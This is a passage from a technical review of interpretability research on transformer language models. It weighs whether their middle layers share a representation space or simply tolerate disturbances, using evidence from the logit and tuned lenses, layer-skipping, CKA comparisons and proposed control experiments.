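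Generic robustness can explain this if later layers absorb disturbances to different degrees. That assumption fits almost any result unless someone measures the absorption separately. Tao and colleagues measured it by giving Pythia models from early and late in training disturbances of the same relative size. Over training, the response to the smallest disturbances grew but the response to the largest fell, so a single number cannot describe how robust the model is.

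The fragility of reasoning also fits both explanations. A shared representation space would let later layers use earlier results, which would make order matter. It therefore predicts tolerance to shuffling only if layers rarely use information that another layer has just written. Generic robustness can explain the same benchmark results through small errors that make exact answers wrong.

Tao and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether maths depends on different layers. In three models, they tracked how training changed the effect of skipping each layer on general text, maths problems and code. The pattern of change on two kinds of text predicted the pattern on the third with a median correlation of 0.944. If maths had developed its own set of critical layers, the agreement should be lower. However, they measured next-token predictions on given text, including the wording of the maths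 problems, so averaging could hide a few layers that matter only for calculations.

### Whether the code changes with depth

The logit lens, which reads intermediate layers with the final output matrix, is a rough test of whether all layers encode predictions in the same way. If they did, it would work throughout the network, but Belrose and colleagues found that it often fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

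The logit lens is also biased towards certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues therefore built the tuned lens, which adds a trained translator for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l).

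Here h is the stream at layer l, A_l is a matrix and b_l is a constant vector. They trained A_l and b_l to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, keeping the model frozen. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and far less bias than the logit lens.

Layers could share a code and still need separate translators, because a translator can also compensate for the updates that later layers have yet to add. The vector b_l can supply the average of those updates, and the matrix A_l can approximate their effect on particular features. If later layers reliably double the strength of a feature, the best translator for an early layer doubles it too, even if the feature's direction never changes. The translators also convert into the format of the final layer, which Sun and colleagues place outside the middle group.

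Belrose and colleagues compared the middle layers more directly by applying the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to the residual stream at another and measuring the increase in loss. The penalty was small for nearby layers and generally grew with distance. It was also lower when the stream's statistics at the two layers were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Part of the penalty may arise because the amount of computation remaining differs between layers, but the pattern is consistent with a representation that changes gradually.

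A gradual change in the representation from layer to layer would reconcile much of the evidence. If, for illustration, the direction for a feature turned by 2 degrees per layer, a layer moved ten places would still pick up cos 20° ≈ 94% of the feature's strength, while a layer moved 25 places would pick up only 64%. Shuffling layers over short distances would then do little harm, and shuffling them over long distances would do more. Neighbouring layers would represent features in nearly the same way, but a direction would not have the same meaning across all the middle layers.

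Sparse autoencoders could test, feature by feature, whether the middle layers share a representation space. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs each residual stream vector from a few entries in a long list of learned directions, many of which correspond to a recognizable feature. A researcher can train one on each layer's residual stream, then match the directions from different layers. If the layers share a space, a feature such as "city name" should have nearly the same direction in each layer and be active on the same tokens.

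Matching features across layers can mislead on its own, because the residual stream preserves whatever a layer writes. A feature written at layer 8 will appear in the lists for layers 10 and 20 even if no layer in between uses it. A stronger test would look for features that several layers write independently and check whether those layers write them in the same direction. It would then change the stream along that direction and check whether several later layers respond in the same way.

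Some direct evidence suggests that residual connections keep the representation from rotating between layers. Jiang and colleagues trained nine-layer perceptrons to recognize handwritten digits, with and without residual connections. They compared cosine similarity with CKA, a measure of whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, regardless of any rotation of the whole space. They also applied the final classifier to every layer.

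Jiang and colleagues found that, without residual connections, high CKA did not come with high cosine similarity or high accuracy, so two layers could hold similar information in rotated forms. With residual connections, CKA tracked the accuracy of the final classifier at each layer. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues suggested, that residual connections lead to a common representation. However, the networks were tiny, and Jiang and colleagues did not rearrange their layers.

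### Size against direction

If only the size of a disturbance matters, a larger edit should always do more harm. He and colleagues found a counterexample in Qwen3 models. In attention, each token position collects "value" vectors from other positions. In one edit, they took the vectors each position collects from the others and removed the part parallel to that position's own value vector. In another, they removed the part of attention's update that is parallel to the residual stream.

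In Qwen3-0.6B, the first edit changed attention's output by 49% of its length and the second by 25%. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the first edit changed perplexity by less than one point, while the second did more damage. The sizes and the damage were measured in different models, but the reversal is large enough to make it doubtful that size alone explains the damage. It shows that the model responds differently to different directions, but not that those directions mean the same thing across the middle layers.

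Tao and colleagues skipped a layer, which disturbs the residual stream by removing that layer's update, and measured how much of the disturbance remained at the end of the network. For comparison, they disturbed the stream with random vectors of the same size, perpendicular to the missing update, and with missing updates from other token positions. They did this at three layers of Pythia-160M and three of OLMo-2 7B.

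In Pythia, after adjusting for size, the disturbance from a missing update left the later layers about 10% larger than a random one early in training and about 3% smaller at the end. It was 3% to 4% larger than a missing update from another token at both stages. The later layers therefore shrink a missing update about as much as they shrink noise. This is the best support for generic robustness, because the shrinking doesn't seem to depend on the disturbance being familiar.

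The support is limited because the averages combine layers that behave differently, and two disturbances that arrive at the same size can change the prediction by different amounts. Tao and colleagues found that knowing the type of direction let them predict less than one percentage point more of the variation in output divergence, and they had set one point in advance as the smallest meaningful gain. Their experiment also tested skipping layers, whereas shuffled layers disturb the stream through their cross-terms.

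Some image networks tolerate an even cruder change. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, gave single layers of trained networks new random weights. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they changed. In residual networks, they could change many of the blocks this way with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that the input, which is carried past each block unchanged, dominates whatever such a block adds to it.

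Resetting one block at a time to its weights from before training raised the average error of a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10 only from 8.54% to 8.74%. In a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a harder dataset, it raised the error from 34.74% to 38.54%. The reset blocks cannot have been using a learned code, so a network's tolerance of changes to its layers is weak evidence about what those layers encode.

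When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust blocks of the 152-layer network together, the network performed poorly. It performed much better when they reset a different set of blocks, making up about half of the network's layers. Robustness to one disturbance therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to many, which matters because shuffling disturbs every layer in a stretch at once.

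### Controls that would separate the explanations

Replacing each real update with a random vector of the same length would be too severe a control for shuffling. Shuffling produced an error of 0.67 in the earlier calculation for ten layers, whereas random replacement would produce an error of about 4.5.

A fairer control would run the same layers in their normal order, then add a random vector of the same length as the error that shuffling causes. If both versions did the same harm, the size of the error would be enough to explain it. If the shuffled version did less harm, its errors would lie in directions that later layers tolerate, and if it did more, shuffling would be damaging information that later layers need. Sun and colleagues did not run this control. The closest evidence on language models comes from Tao and colleagues and from the noise test by Lys and colleagues, in which random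 noise as large as an extra looped update barely changed Gemma's accuracy.

A layer borrowed from a separately trained model of the same design would make updates of roughly normal size, but it would read and write in the other model's directions. There is no reason for the two models to use the same directions, since rotating a model's entire residual stream, along with the weights that read and write it, leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the borrowed layer did no more harm than a shuffled layer from the same model, the model's tolerance of shuffling would not depend on a shared representation space.

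One can build a similar control without a second model by rotating the stream before a layer and rotating its update back afterwards:

y = x + Qᵀ f(Qx),

where Q is a random rotation. The rotation preserves the length of the stream but scrambles its code. Because the layer may make larger or smaller updates on such an input, the test should rescale them to their usual length.

Testing a borrowed layer with a trained translator on each side would complete the comparison. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) was enough to join parts of two separately trained networks with little loss. If the borrowed layer worked only with the translators, mismatched representations would be the cause of its failure without them.

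**Networks without residual connections.** Sun and colleagues proposed repeating their experiments on transformers trained without residual connections, but did not run them. A collapse would not distinguish the two explanations, because removing the connections takes away both the shared coordinates and the unchanged copy of the input that makes updates small by comparison. Training otherwise identical models with the connections but with updates of different sizes would be more informative. If tolerance depended on update size while a test such as translator transfer showed the same degree of shared code, that would support the generic explanation.

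Rearranging the layers of an untrained model is a poor test of robustness because its predictions are nearly random to begin with. The cosine similarities between its layers' hidden states are more useful because they show how much similarity the architecture produces before training. The saved Pythia checkpoints include untrained models, so the similarity matrices that Sun and colleagues computed for the finished models could be recomputed at the start of training. If the beginning, middle and end blocks already appeared there, they could not be evidence of a learned representation space.
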